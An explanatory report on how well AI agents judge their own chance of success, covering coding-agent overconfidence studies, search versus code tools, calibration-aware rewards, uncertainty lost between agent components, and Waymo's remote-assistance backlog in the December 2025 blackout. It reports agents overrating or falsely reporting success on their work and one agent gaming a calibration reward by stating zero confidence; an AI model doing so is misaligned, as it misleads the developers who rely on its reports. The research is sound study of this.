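A coding agent may read dozens of files, edit several and run many commands before it hands over its work. A developer who can't check all of this needs to know how likely the result is to be right. Programming is a good place to test an agent's predictions of its own success, because automated tests can show afterwards whether the code works.

In the coding studies below, each agent worked on a copy of the code that changed only when the agent edited it. The results therefore show how well agents judge the difficulty of a task and the quality of their own work, but not whether they notice changing conditions, such as a colleague rewriting the same file or an outside library releasing a new version.

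### Forecasts before and after the work

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, randomly sampled 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems whose solutions change an average of 107 lines across about four files. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted the tasks. For each model, a separate agent built on it estimated the chance of success. This second agent could read the code but not run it, so it had no test results.

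Before the work began, the estimating agent saw only the task and the repository. It then saw the record of the run at three points, and finally the finished patch (the set of changes to the code). The table shows the average estimates.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
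| Halfway | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three-quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the work, ordinary review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After the work, looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |

In the ordinary review, every model's estimate was more than twice its actual success rate. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for successful tasks were below 30%.

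A developer would have made better predictions by using each agent's past success rate than by relying on the agent's own estimates. Predicting a 35% chance of success for every GPT task gives a Brier score of 0.23 (lower is better), and using the past success rates of Gemini and Claude gives 0.17 and 0.20. The best scores from any of the prompting methods were 0.31 for GPT, 0.51 for Gemini and 0.26 for Claude.

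The estimates were also poor at separating successes from failures. GPT's AUROC was 0.62 before the work (95% interval 0.50 to 0.75) and 0.58 after it (0.46 to 0.70). Claude's was 0.64 before (0.49 to 0.78) and 0.55 after (0.42 to 0.67), and Gemini's was 0.53 before and 0.51 after. AUROC was slightly higher before the work for all three models, even though the estimating agent had less information then. But the intervals are wide, and none of the differences is statistically significant. Gemini's figures are especially uncertain because it had only 22 successes.

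Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is. In one task, the agent had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the work began, the estimating agent gave a 45% chance of success, because the solution depended on exact setting names that it could not look up. The reviewer raised the estimate to 82% after seeing a tidy patch, but the patch failed.

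In a smaller test on 25 tasks, GPT and Gemini were each overconfident about both their own patches and the other's, so favouritism towards a model's own work doesn't explain the overconfidence. Both models rated GPT's patches higher than Gemini's, GPT by 23 points and Gemini by 19.

Another possible cause is the feedback that coding agents receive. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) tested an agent in business-management software, where it almost always reported success, no matter how poor its solution was. Badly formed commands produced error messages, but bad business decisions did not. Training on programming tasks may teach agents to treat code that runs without errors as correct. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it by varying the training.

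Task difficulty probably matters too. On the single questions in *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 had an expected calibration error of 0.141, compared with 0.37 when it reviewed finished patches. It answered 74.5% of those questions correctly but completed only 27% of the coding tasks. The hard-easy effect would produce a gap in this direction even if task length itself did not affect calibration.

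### Confidence during the work

As the agents worked, confidence fell in 71% of GPT's runs and 97% of Claude's. Kaddour and colleagues call this "cold feet". By the last checkpoint, Claude's average estimate of its chance of success was 17%, ten percentage points below its actual success rate.

The estimates began far too high, so some decline improved them. GPT's expected calibration error fell from 0.32 to 0.19 between the first and last checkpoints. But confidence fell about as much in successful runs as in failing ones, and the two groups' averages stayed within five points of each other. Claude's confidence fell slightly more in successful runs (46 points) than in failing ones (38 points). A rule that stopped runs when confidence dropped would therefore have stopped successful and failing runs alike. Gemini was a partial exception, because its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64.

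Claude's estimate then jumped from 17% at the last checkpoint to 61% in the review of the finished patch, although the underlying success rate was the same. The prompts may partly explain the jump. The prompt used during the work told the estimating agent to consider signs of confusion, while the review prompt presented a complete patch and asked whether it was correct.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) saw confidence move in the opposite direction. They gave ten OpenAI and Claude models 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, another set of programming problems, and asked each model to estimate its chance of success after every action, up to 70 actions. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident.

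The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, so their discrimination between successes and failures improved at first. Their confidence then rose slowly on the tasks they failed, and discrimination dropped below its starting level. Only four of the ten models were significantly better at telling success from failure after finishing the work than after their first action. Models with reasoning switched on did no better than the others.

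Several differences between the two studies could explain their disagreement. Barkan and colleagues asked the working agent, while Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate agent that read the record. The studies also used different models and tasks. A developer can't assume that an agent's confidence will drift in a particular direction, or that the drift will be informative.

Confidence may become useful only when the agent has nearly finished. *Last Step Matters* (2026) compared agents' confidence at the final step with their average over the first 70% of the run. Final-step confidence was 15 points higher than the earlier average in successful runs and 6 points lower in failed ones. The paper suggests this is because agents keep changing their approach, so their early confidence often refers to a plan they later abandon.

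A warning at the end of a run can stop a bad patch from being used, but it can't recover the time already spent. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) tested agents on tasks that were impossible because the agents lacked a necessary capability. Runs in which they carried on and failed used 2.3 to 5.0 times as many tokens as runs in which they stopped early.

### Asking the reviewer to look for bugs

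Kaddour and colleagues also tried a review prompt that told the reviewer to search for bugs before estimating the chance of success. In one task, a patch was supposed to make a library website return an extra book identifier, but it failed. The ordinary reviewer had seen a sensible one-line change and given it an 85% chance. The bug-hunting reviewer had traced what happened to the identifier afterwards, found that another part of the program would drop it, and given the patch a 25% chance.

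Searching for bugs reduced overconfidence in all three models by 13 to 15 points. If a developer accepted every patch rated at least 70% likely to succeed and sent the rest to a person, 72% of the failing patches would get through with the ordinary review, compared with 45% with the bug search. The bug search cost $0.52 per task, and the ordinary review cost $0.23.

For GPT, though, the bug-hunting prompt lowered estimates almost equally for patches that worked (11 points) and patches that failed (12 points). The researchers also recalibrated the estimates from the ordinary review using Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to estimates with known outcomes and uses it to convert each estimate into a probability. This reduced GPT's expected calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01, while the bug-hunting prompt reduced it only to 0.30. A fitted curve can remove the entire average gap of 39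 points, but the prompt's reduction was not fitted to that gap and removed only 13 points.

But recalibration could not help GPT tell good patches from bad ones, because it doesn't change the order of the estimates. The AUROC stays at 0.58. With so little discrimination, the corrected estimates have to stay fairly close to 35% for every patch, much like the flat agent's in the ten-task example. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) reports the same limitation in other code-writing models, whose corrected scores added little information beyond the overall pass rate.

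Bug-hunting seems to have helped Claude and Gemini distinguish failing patches from working ones, which recalibration could not do. It lowered Claude's estimates by 16 points for failing patches and 8 for working ones, and Gemini's by 18 and 5. Claude's AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.64 and Gemini's from 0.51 to 0.57. With so few successes, these differences could be due to chance (p = 0.09 for Claude and 0.18 for Gemini).

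A second opinion from another company's model would not have been a reliable check. In 87% of cases, all three models agreed before the work on whether the task would succeed, but they were right in only 13% of those cases. When they looked for bugs, they agreed in 44% of cases and were right in 38% of those.

People can also miss defects without realising it. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants supervised a coding agent whose work contained hidden defects. They were about as confident when they missed a defect as when they fixed it, and seeing how their first solutions had performed did not improve their calibration. But they spent longer on the tasks where they fixed the defect, so the time a reviewer spends may be a better sign of a careful check than the reviewer's confidence.

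### Contracts with a penalty for failure

Barkan and colleagues let models decide which jobs to take, because an inaccurate forecast does harm only if it affects a decision. They first had the models forecast their success on 1,140 short Python tasks, with reasoning switched off so that a model couldn't solve the task in its reasoning before giving its forecast. Every model was overconfident, though most were better than chance at telling which tasks they could do. More capable Claude models were less overconfident, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

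They then offered each model nine contracts in a row. A correct solution earned $1, a wrong one cost $1, and declining cost nothing. Before each decision the model estimated its chance of success, and after each accepted contract it received the result. The researchers chose tasks so that the model could solve half of them on average. Accepting every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while accepting only the ones it could solve would average $0.50 per contract offered.

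The models' choices were approximately rational given their own estimates. Each model mostly accepted contracts when its stated chance of success was above a certain threshold and declined the rest. The models were also risk-averse, so this threshold was higher than the 50% at which a contract breaks even. They still accepted too many bad contracts because their estimates were too high. An estimate of 80% implies an expected gain of $0.60 per contract, but if the true chance is 50%, the model gains nothing on average.

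Each model wrote its estimate and its decision in the same reply, which may have made the choices look more consistent. Even so, stated confidence predicted behaviour much better here than in Joshi's chess experiment, where the model often captured a piece it had not named as a likely target.

Experience helped some models much more than others. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many contracts as before, and its profit stayed around zero. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half, which raised its profit. GPT-4.5 and the other Sonnet models also learned to earn considerably more, while Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models. All the models remained at least somewhat overconfident. After failing half the tasks they had attempted, they still predicted success more than half the time.

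The successful models mainly became more selective, and their ability to recognise which tasks they could do improved only slightly. Even a modest ability to do this is profitable for a model that declines its least promising contracts. Suppose it accepts half of the contracts it is offered and solves 70% of those. It earns 0.5 × (0.70 − 0.30), or $0.20, per contract offered, compared with nothing if it accepts them all.

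Claude 3.5 Sonnet's acceptance rate fell much further than its stated chance of success, so it became more cautious without becoming much better calibrated. The instructions encouraged this caution by describing failure on an accepted contract as a sign of overconfidence and telling the models to be more careful in future. GPT-4.1 received the same instructions and barely changed.

The contracts did not test whether models can adapt to change, since the chance of a solvable task was 50% throughout. Researchers could test this by making later contracts harder without telling the model, then counting how many it fails before it starts declining more of them.

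### From single steps to whole tasks

A coding agent can be right to be confident in every step of a task and still have a high chance of failing the whole task. If a task has 20 steps, each has a 97% chance of success and the errors are independent, the chance of getting every step right is 0.97²⁰, or about 54%.

Errors in real work are often linked. If an agent misreads the instructions, many later steps will go wrong for the same reason. If all 20 steps succeed or fail together, and each has a 97% chance of success, the chance of a perfect run is also 97%. If at most one step can fail in any run, the 3% risks add up to 60% and the chance of a perfect run is 40%. The confidence in each step is the same in all these cases, so we can't use it to determine which one applies.

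Lin and colleagues give the formula for two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂. The chance that both succeed is

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between the two outcomes. If each step succeeds half the time and they are independent, both succeed 25% of the time. With a correlation of 1 the figure is 50%, and with a correlation of −1 it is zero. An agent that states 50% for each step is perfectly calibrated on steps in all three cases.

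Multiplying the step probabilities gives the right answer if each one is the chance that a step succeeds given that all the earlier ones did, but agents don't usually report this. The calculation also assumes that any mistake ruins the task, although an agent can often undo a bad edit or try another approach. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) argues that agents should instead estimate, at every step, whether the whole task will succeed. Many different actions can lead to a correct solution, so it is often unclear whether a single step was right.

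Lin and colleagues measured the effect of linked errors in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent does chores. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, made 512 attempts of up to 50 steps each. A planning program calculated the distance to the goal, and a step counted as correct if it did not increase that distance. Multiplying the average success rates of the first 20 steps gave a 49.0% chance of completing them all without an error, equivalent to about 96.5% per step. The actual chance was 62.2%. Runs that had gone well so far were more likely to keep going well, so multiplying the averages underestimated the agent's reliability.

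Slight overconfidence about each step can cause much greater overconfidence about the whole task. If an agent gives each step a 97% chance of success when the true chance is 92%, its implied chance of completing 20 independent steps is 54%, but the true chance is 19%. In an experiment with chains of four questions, Lin and colleagues found that calibration errors of 0.16 to 0.20 on single questions grew to between 0.36 and 0.53 for whole chains.

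An agent can be underconfident about its current step and overconfident about the whole task. In the last ten of the 50 steps allowed in ALFWorld, Qwen's confidence in its current step was 31 points too low, while its forecast for the whole task was 42 points too high. Successful runs tend to finish early, so those still going near the limit are mostly failures, and the agent did not lower its forecast enough to reflect this. Counting steps predicted failure better than asking the agent, with an AUROC of 0.755 compared with 0.533. But on research questions that took only about three steps each, the step count had little or no advantage.

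The first mistake usually came early, about a third of the way through a run for Qwen and a fifth of the way for Llama-3.1-8B. Both models' average confidence in that step was about 85%. In around six out of ten of these runs, the agent got back to where it had been before the mistake, but no more than one in ten went on to succeed, because recovering had used up too many of the 50 steps. Calling for help only once the agent loses confidence would often be too late.

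Information from the whole run can produce a better estimate. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, trained a simple model on 48 measurements of token probabilities and other features of each run, such as its length. On very hard academic questions, the model's estimates had an expected calibration error of 0.031, compared with 0.656 for stated confidence. AUROC rose only from 0.614 to 0.644, so most of the gain came from correcting the general level of confidence. Like Platt scaling, the method needs past runs with known outcomes.

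### Models released later in 2026

Newer models complete more tasks, but many still overrate their work. In an early part of the *AgentTime* study, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents to recreate programs without seeing the source code and then score themselves from 0 to 100. Hidden tests provided the true scores. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated themselves by 20 points on average. GPT-5.6 Sol also overrated itself, sometimes giving itself more than 90 when the true score was below 50.

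Claude Opus 5 usually underrated itself, typically by more than 10 points. Its average true score was 96.8, which left it almost no room to overrate itself, so this may be another case of the hard-easy effect. On one of the few tasks that went badly, both Opus 5 and Sol scored themselves at around 70, but their true scores were 7 and 14.5.

The way the researchers asked for scores may also matter. They had Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 include a score at the end of their work, but asked Opus 5 and Sol for one in a separate question afterwards. A reader of *your agents are not time aware*, an earlier account of the experiments, pointed out that a separate question may suggest that something is wrong with the work. This can't fully explain Opus 5's modest scores, because Sol received the same question and still overrated its work. The scores also estimate how many tests a program would pass rather than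 the probability of success, so they aren't directly comparable with the earlier results.

In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) tested one large model, GLM-5.2, and two small ones on command-line tasks, such as configuring a server or repairing code. Each model estimated its probability of success before starting and then made 32 attempts.

| | Success rate, easier set | Overconfidence (points) | Success rate, harder set | Overconfidence (points) |
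|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 72.8% | 13 | 62.3% | 15 |
| Tmax-9B | 55.1% | 22 | 31.5% | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.0% | 38 | 21.6% | 41 |

The large model was the least overconfident. All three models lowered their forecasts on the harder tasks by nearly as much as their success rates fell, so each model's average overconfidence was almost the same on both sets. A correction fitted on the easier tasks would have removed most of it on the harder ones. This is more encouraging than the results for changes of language, but two sets of tasks are too few to show that the pattern holds generally.

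More capable models are not always better calibrated. Lin and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro and the older Qwen2.5-32B the same research questions. Gemini answered more of them correctly (71.7% compared with 65.7%), but the calibration error of its forecasts, measured throughout each run, was 0.248, about twice Qwen's 0.125.

More reasoning may not help much either. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) found that it had almost no effect on how much agents overestimated their final scores, but giving them more information about the task reduced the error. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) tested eight models on tasks in physical or simulated surroundings. All eight judged their results more accurately after the work than before it, but they generally still overestimated how much they had completed.

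Coding agents do not always judge their success more accurately after seeing the finished work. On one of Suvarna and colleagues' tasks, Qwen3.5-9B predicted an 18% chance of success before starting, and it succeeded in one of its 32 attempts. When it reviewed those attempts, it rated 31 of them as successful.

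## Agents that trust noisy search results

Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, found that searching the web made a language model more confident in its wrong answers, while running code made it less confident in them. An agent that relies on search has reason to be less sure of itself, because search results are noisy. A sound page can appear next to an irrelevant or false one, and the agent gets a page of results whether or not any of them answers its question. A code interpreter, which runs programs the model writes, is deterministic, meaning that the same program normally gives the same output. The agent also sees an error message when a command fails.

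### Web search and code compared

The main comparison used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model. It answered from memory, with instructions for using a tool, and after training by reinforcement learning, which mainly rewarded correct answers. The search questions came from Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, and HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several sources. The code questions came from two years of the AIME maths competition and from MATH-500, an easier set of problems. Xuan and colleagues measured confidence only on questions the model got wrong in all three set-ups.

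| | Accuracy from memory | With tool | With tool and training | Confidence when wrong, from memory | With tool | With tool and training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (search) | 15.5% | 34.3% | 43.1% | 87.9% | 90.1% | 94.8% |
| HotpotQA (search) | 18.7% | 22.4% | 27.4% | 85.9% | 91.1% | 96.7% |
| AIME 2024 (code) | 12.2% | 4.4% | 18.2% | 96.8% | 91.5% | 86.8% |
| AIME 2025 (code) | 15.7% | 5.8% | 19.8% | 96.8% | 90.4% | 87.9% |
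| MATH-500 (code) | 63.4% | 48.6% | 77.0% | 97.1% | 91.3% | 89.0% |

Agents trained to use search were 7 to 11 points more confident in their wrong answers than agents answering from memory, while those trained to use code were 8 to 10 points less confident. Both differences were statistically significant.

But the model's confidence in its wrong answers was initially about ten points higher for maths than for factual questions. When it used the tools without extra training, its confidence in wrong answers was between 90% and 92% on all five tests. The search agent became clearly more overconfident than the code agent only after training, and even then the code agent was almost 90% confident in its wrong answers.

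Confidence in wrong answers also doesn't show how often the agent is wrong. ECE does reflect this, and for the trained search agent it was 0.528 on Natural Questions and 0.699 on HotpotQA. The trained code agent used a deterministic tool but was still poorly calibrated on hard problems. Its ECE was 0.151 on MATH-500 but about 0.69 on both AIME tests, about as high as the search agent's on HotpotQA.

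Search made the agent more confident in its wrong answers, but it is less clear that it made the agent worse calibrated overall. It may even have improved calibration on Natural Questions. If the model was about as confident in all its answers from memory as in the wrong ones, its confidence exceeded its accuracy by about 72 points. After training with search, the gap was at most 53 points, because accuracy had risen more than confidence. On HotpotQA, the same rough calculation gives a gap of about 67 points before and 70 after.

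### Why search might raise confidence

Xuan and colleagues blame this overconfidence on a lack of negative feedback. A faulty program often crashes, whereas a search nearly always returns something. They suggest that the agent mistakenly treats passages as evidence because they share words with the question, and assumes it has checked its answer because it has searched. They did not vary the passages in their experiments to test this explanation.

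Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, gave two small models a passage containing the right answer, either alone or with two others. Adding irrelevant passages raised the models' average confidence. When the two extra passages supported a wrong answer, confidence stayed about the same, although the contradiction should have lowered it, and calibration became much worse. These results support the proposed cause, but Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the misleading passages and the models had only about eight billion parameters, so larger models facing real search results may behave differently.

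Noise alone does not explain the overconfidence. Xuan and colleagues also tested search agents on SimpleQA Verified, another set of factual questions, using either a 2018 copy of Wikipedia or live web search. Calibration was better with live search, which they describe as the noisier source. For the ordinary agent built on Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy rose from 34.8% with the old Wikipedia to 76.2% with live search, and ECE fell from 0.610 to 0.213.

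If the agent was overconfident throughout, its mean confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE, or about 96% with the old Wikipedia and 97% with live search. Its confidence hardly changed, although it was more than twice as likely to be right with live search. The main fault seems to be that the agent did not become less confident when a search failed to find the answer. Participants in the urn experiments likewise paid too little attention to how reliable their signals were. Qwen3-4B, a newer model, adjusted its confidence more, from 71% with the old Wikipedia to 99% with live search by the same calculation.

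Good search results can also improve a model's judgment of evidence. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy at choosing the right confidence category for scientific claims rose from 48.7% to 89.3% when it could search online. The task was to judge how well supported each claim was, not whether the model's own answer was correct.

Xuan and colleagues also tested the two tools on different kinds of question. A model can often check a maths answer by working it out another way, which it can't do with an obscure date. Its confidence in wrong maths answers also started at 97%, so it had little room to rise.

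Training may also affect confidence. On Natural Questions, access to search raised confidence in wrong answers by only 2.2 points, and training added another 4.7. Rewarding correct answers without penalising confident mistakes could have this effect, but training lowered the code agent's confidence, so this cannot be the whole explanation. A better test would use questions that either search or code could answer, such as a city's average rainfall, which an agent could find on a web page or calculate from a table of measurements.

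### Rewarding accuracy and calibration together

Xuan and colleagues then trained search agents to state a confidence, q, with each answer, and made the reward depend on it. They first tried an existing method that subtracts the Brier score from the reward for accuracy. A correct answer receives 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one receives −q². Both rewards are zero when q is zero, so an agent can avoid every penalty by giving up on hard questions and stating zero confidence.

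This seems to be what Qwen2.5-3B learned. Its ECE on SimpleQA Verified fell to 0.027, but its accuracy was only 21.2%. Its scores match those of an agent that always states either 0% or 100% confidence. If it behaved this way, then out of 1,000 questions it stated 100% for 239 answers, 212 of them correct, and 0% for the other 761.

Their own reward keeps correct and wrong answers apart:

- correct: 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − q)²)
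- wrong: −β₂q²

The two positive β values set how much calibration counts. A correct answer earns at least 1 and a wrong one at most 0. If the β values are equal, an agent still does best on average by stating its true chance of success, p. With both set to 1, an honest agent earns p + p² on average, compared with p² under the older reward. Raising its chance of success from 10% to 20% therefore adds 0.13 to its expected reward instead of 0.03, so hard questions remain worth attempting.

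The table compares ordinary agents built on Qwen2.5-3B with agents trained on the new reward.

| | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, new reward | ECE, ordinary | ECE, new reward | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, new reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 43.1% | 45.5% | 0.528 | 0.303 | 0.600 | 0.699 |
| HotpotQA | 27.4% | 29.2% | 0.699 | 0.286 | 0.599 | 0.688 |
| SimpleQA Verified, old Wikipedia | 34.8% | 36.6% | 0.610 | 0.192 | 0.702 | 0.763 |
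| SimpleQA Verified, live search | 76.2% | 76.2% | 0.213 | 0.175 | 0.659 | 0.823 |
| AIME 2024 | 18.2% | 20.8% | 0.692 | 0.573 | 0.489 | 0.548 |
| AIME 2025 | 19.8% | 21.1% | 0.687 | 0.519 | 0.498 | 0.695 |
| MATH-500 | 77.0% | 76.9% | 0.151 | 0.057 | 0.622 | 0.636 |

The search agent was trained only on Natural Questions and HotpotQA with the old Wikipedia, yet its expected calibration error (ECE) fell by 68% on SimpleQA Verified. Temperature scaling reduced ECE only from 0.610 to 0.583, but this is a weak comparison because the researchers set the temperature to 1.5 instead of fitting it to data. The agent's higher AUROC is better evidence that it did more than learn to lower its confidence in every answer.

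The benefit was less consistent with live search. ECE fell from 0.204 to 0.176 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.140 to 0.034 for Qwen3-4B, but AUROC also fell, from 0.831 to 0.790 and from 0.825 to 0.765. The drop in AUROC means the agents' confidence became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, so a developer who uses it to decide which answers a person should check could be worse off.

For the maths tests, the researchers trained a code-using agent with the same reward. The results show that the method can work with another tool, but they don't show that a search agent's calibration carries over to maths. On AIME, ECE was still above 0.5 after this training.

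### How uncertainty is lost between components

These agents stated their confidence only once, with the final answer. *DualStake* (2026) instead adds confidence estimates at each step, because an agent's uncertainty changes as it retrieves more information. In a larger system, one component may write the search query, another may read the results, and a third may answer the user. The third can account for uncertainty in the earlier steps only if the other two pass on their confidence estimates.

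*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how an uncertain decision can become a tidy query, summary or answer that the next component trusts too much. *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) had earlier argued that passing a claim through a tool does not make it better justified.

One example from Shi and colleagues is a question about which country the composer of *The Dark Knight*'s soundtrack was born in. The question is ambiguous because the film had two composers, Hans Zimmer and James Newton Howard.

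The agent first sends the search tool a query asking for the birthplace of the soundtrack's composer. It may have considered searching for each composer by name, but the query does not show this. The search tool would receive the same words whether the agent had given this query a probability of 0.95 or only 0.36, with two alternatives at 0.34 and 0.30.

The component that reads the results then passes on a summary stating that Zimmer composed the soundtrack and was born in Germany. The results mentioned both composers, but the summary leaves out Howard, who was born in the United States. If the component that wrote the summary estimated a 60% chance that the user meant Zimmer, "Germany" has about a 60% chance of being the answer the user wanted. The final component receives only the summary, confirms Zimmer's birthplace and might report 98% confidence. With an escalation threshold of 80%,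 it would answer when it should have asked which composer the user meant.

The final component cannot recover the 60% by rereading the summary, because a component that was certain the user meant Zimmer could have written the same words. The final component could search again and find Howard, but it has no sign that it needs to.

Mistakes can also become harder to spot as components rework them. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar planted errors at the start of a chain of language-model agents. Later agents turned false figures into calculations and then into prose. The chance that an error escaped detection was 24.6% at the first hand-over and 48.3% at the second.

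### Passing the uncertainty along

Shi and colleagues tested what information one component would need to pass to the next so that the first component's uncertainty could be detected. Qwen-1.5B, a very small model, answered each HotpotQA question 20 times using live web search. The researchers grouped the answers by meaning and labelled the model uncertain on a question when its answers were spread across many groups. They then tested how well a predictor could recover that label from different kinds of information the model might pass on.

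| Information passed on | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.618 | 70.3% |
| Answer and an uncertainty score | 0.667 | 76.7% |
| Answer and a description of the uncertainty in words | 0.785 | 79.2% |
| Answer and the model's internal state | 0.874 | 89.3% |

The internal state, meaning the numbers the network computes while it produces an answer, was the most informative signal. However, passing it on requires access to the model's internals and a receiving component that can use them, and people cannot read it directly. A description in words is easier to use and recovered much of the lost information.

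The accuracy figures may overstate how useful the simpler signals are. By the strict definition the researchers report, the model was uncertain on about 79% of the questions. If the test used the same definition, predicting "uncertain" every time would have been about as accurate as using the description in words. AUROC does not reward giving the same prediction every time.

The test also measured only whether the model's answers varied, so it doesn't show whether they were correct. However, Shi and colleagues report that an uncertainty signal reduced overconfidence in the receiving component for every model they tried.

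*Lost in Communication* measured how well an agent's uncertainty carries over when another agent relays its reply. Across three open models, the two agents' uncertainty correlated only weakly, even when the content of the reply was fixed. Measuring the confidence of the agent that speaks to the user may therefore miss the first agent's doubts.

*Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* found that agents working together did better when they exchanged probabilities instead of just actions, provided the probabilities were calibrated. Biased probabilities could remove the benefit. Partners of the ordinary Qwen2.5-3B search agent would learn little from its confidence, which averaged about 96% even when the agent was usually wrong.

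The number also needs to be passed on with the claim it refers to, and *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (2026) warns that this connection can get lost. In the film example, "60%" refers to the choice of composer, and it would be misleading if the next component applied it to where Zimmer was born.

The evidence behind a warning may matter even more than the warning. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) tested a system in which agents sent a coordinator three things: their progress and uncertainty, the change they wanted, and the tool results behind their request. Removing any of the three lowered the success rate, and removing the tool results lowered it most. In the film example, passing on the search results that named both composers would give the next component the reason to ask the user.

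## Robotaxis that asked for help during the San Francisco blackout

An agent that asks for help needs someone free to answer. On 20 December 2025, during a blackout in San Francisco, driverless taxis run by Alphabet's subsidiary Waymo sent requests for help faster than the company's staff could answer them, and some cars stood still at junctions while they waited.

### The afternoon and evening of 20 December

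A substation fire cut power to nearly a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. A car could also ask a human remote assistant to confirm that it was safe to cross. Waymo (2026) told the state regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission, that a car waits until an assistant has handled its request, which usually happens promptly.

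Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that these assistants answer the cars' questions, and that a car can reject their advice. They do not drive the cars or watch them continuously. According to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), only a US-based team that handles crashes and safety incidents could move a stopped car.

The timeline below combines Waymo's account, the city's records, and the outage times in CBT News' *Waymo resumes robotaxi service in San Francisco after blackout disruptions*.

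| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 1:09 p.m. | The outage began |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reached the substation and had to move a Waymo that was blocking traffic |
| About 3 p.m. | The outage peaked at about 130,000 customers, and Waymo began recalling cars because its own facilities had lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rose well above their usual level, and answers slowed |
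| 5:28 p.m. | Emergency staff first called Waymo about a car that had stopped an ambulance |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspended its ride service |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city received more reports about robotaxis than at any other time that day |

City records in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) list 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. An ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. A stopped Waymo also blocked a fire engine's route to a burning building, and one public transport vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes. One call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold.

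Waymo said its cars had no notable trouble in the first hours. The city's records show some problems during that time, with the car at the substation at 2:20 p.m. and calls to the hotline from about 3 p.m. These few early cases gave Waymo some warning, though they are consistent with a sharp rise in requests at 5 p.m., and the car at the substation may have stopped for a reason other than a dark signal.

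### Stoppages and cars

Waymo recorded 1,593 stoppages in the outage area between noon and 11 p.m. The regulator defines a stoppage as a stop of two minutes or more in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. 829 Waymo cars drove in the area for at least part of that time, so the average was about 1.9 stoppages per car, though a single car could have several.

Some accounts confuse the number of stoppages with the number of cars. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and a summary by the San Francisco County Transportation Authority both refer to more than 1,500 robotaxis, nearly twice as many as were in the area. The Voice of San Francisco correctly distinguishes the stoppages from the roughly 800 cars. Waymo added to the confusion by initially withholding the number of stoppages from the regulator as a trade secret, as Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi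 numbers and blackout timeline* reported.

The 1,593 stoppages include those caused by erratic drivers, heavy traffic and routine delays such as a crowded merge, and they exclude any wait shorter than two minutes, so the total isn't a count of unanswered questions about dark signals either.

More than 96% of the 1,593 stoppages ended with the car driving on by itself. People had to retrieve the rest, at least 63 according to SFCTA, though some of those cars had already parked out of the way. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency workers had moved, while the city counted at least four. The company declined to tell city officials how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

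### Why the requests piled up

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any given time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. It has not published the number on duty during the blackout. If there were also 70 then, and all 829 cars had asked for help at once, each assistant would have had about 12 cars to help, plus any requests from other cities.

Staffing like this can be ample on an ordinary day. Suppose a fleet of 800 cars has helpers who can answer 70 requests a minute, and each car has a 1% chance of needing help in any minute, independently of the others. The helpers would receive about eight requests a minute, and rarely more than 20. After a year of such days, a manager would conclude that the company had far more helpers than it needed.

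Then a blackout raises every car's chance of asking to 10% a minute. The fleet now sends 80 requests a minute, so ten more cars join the queue each minute than leave it. After 15 minutes, 150 cars are waiting, and a car that joins the queue will wait just over two minutes (150/70).

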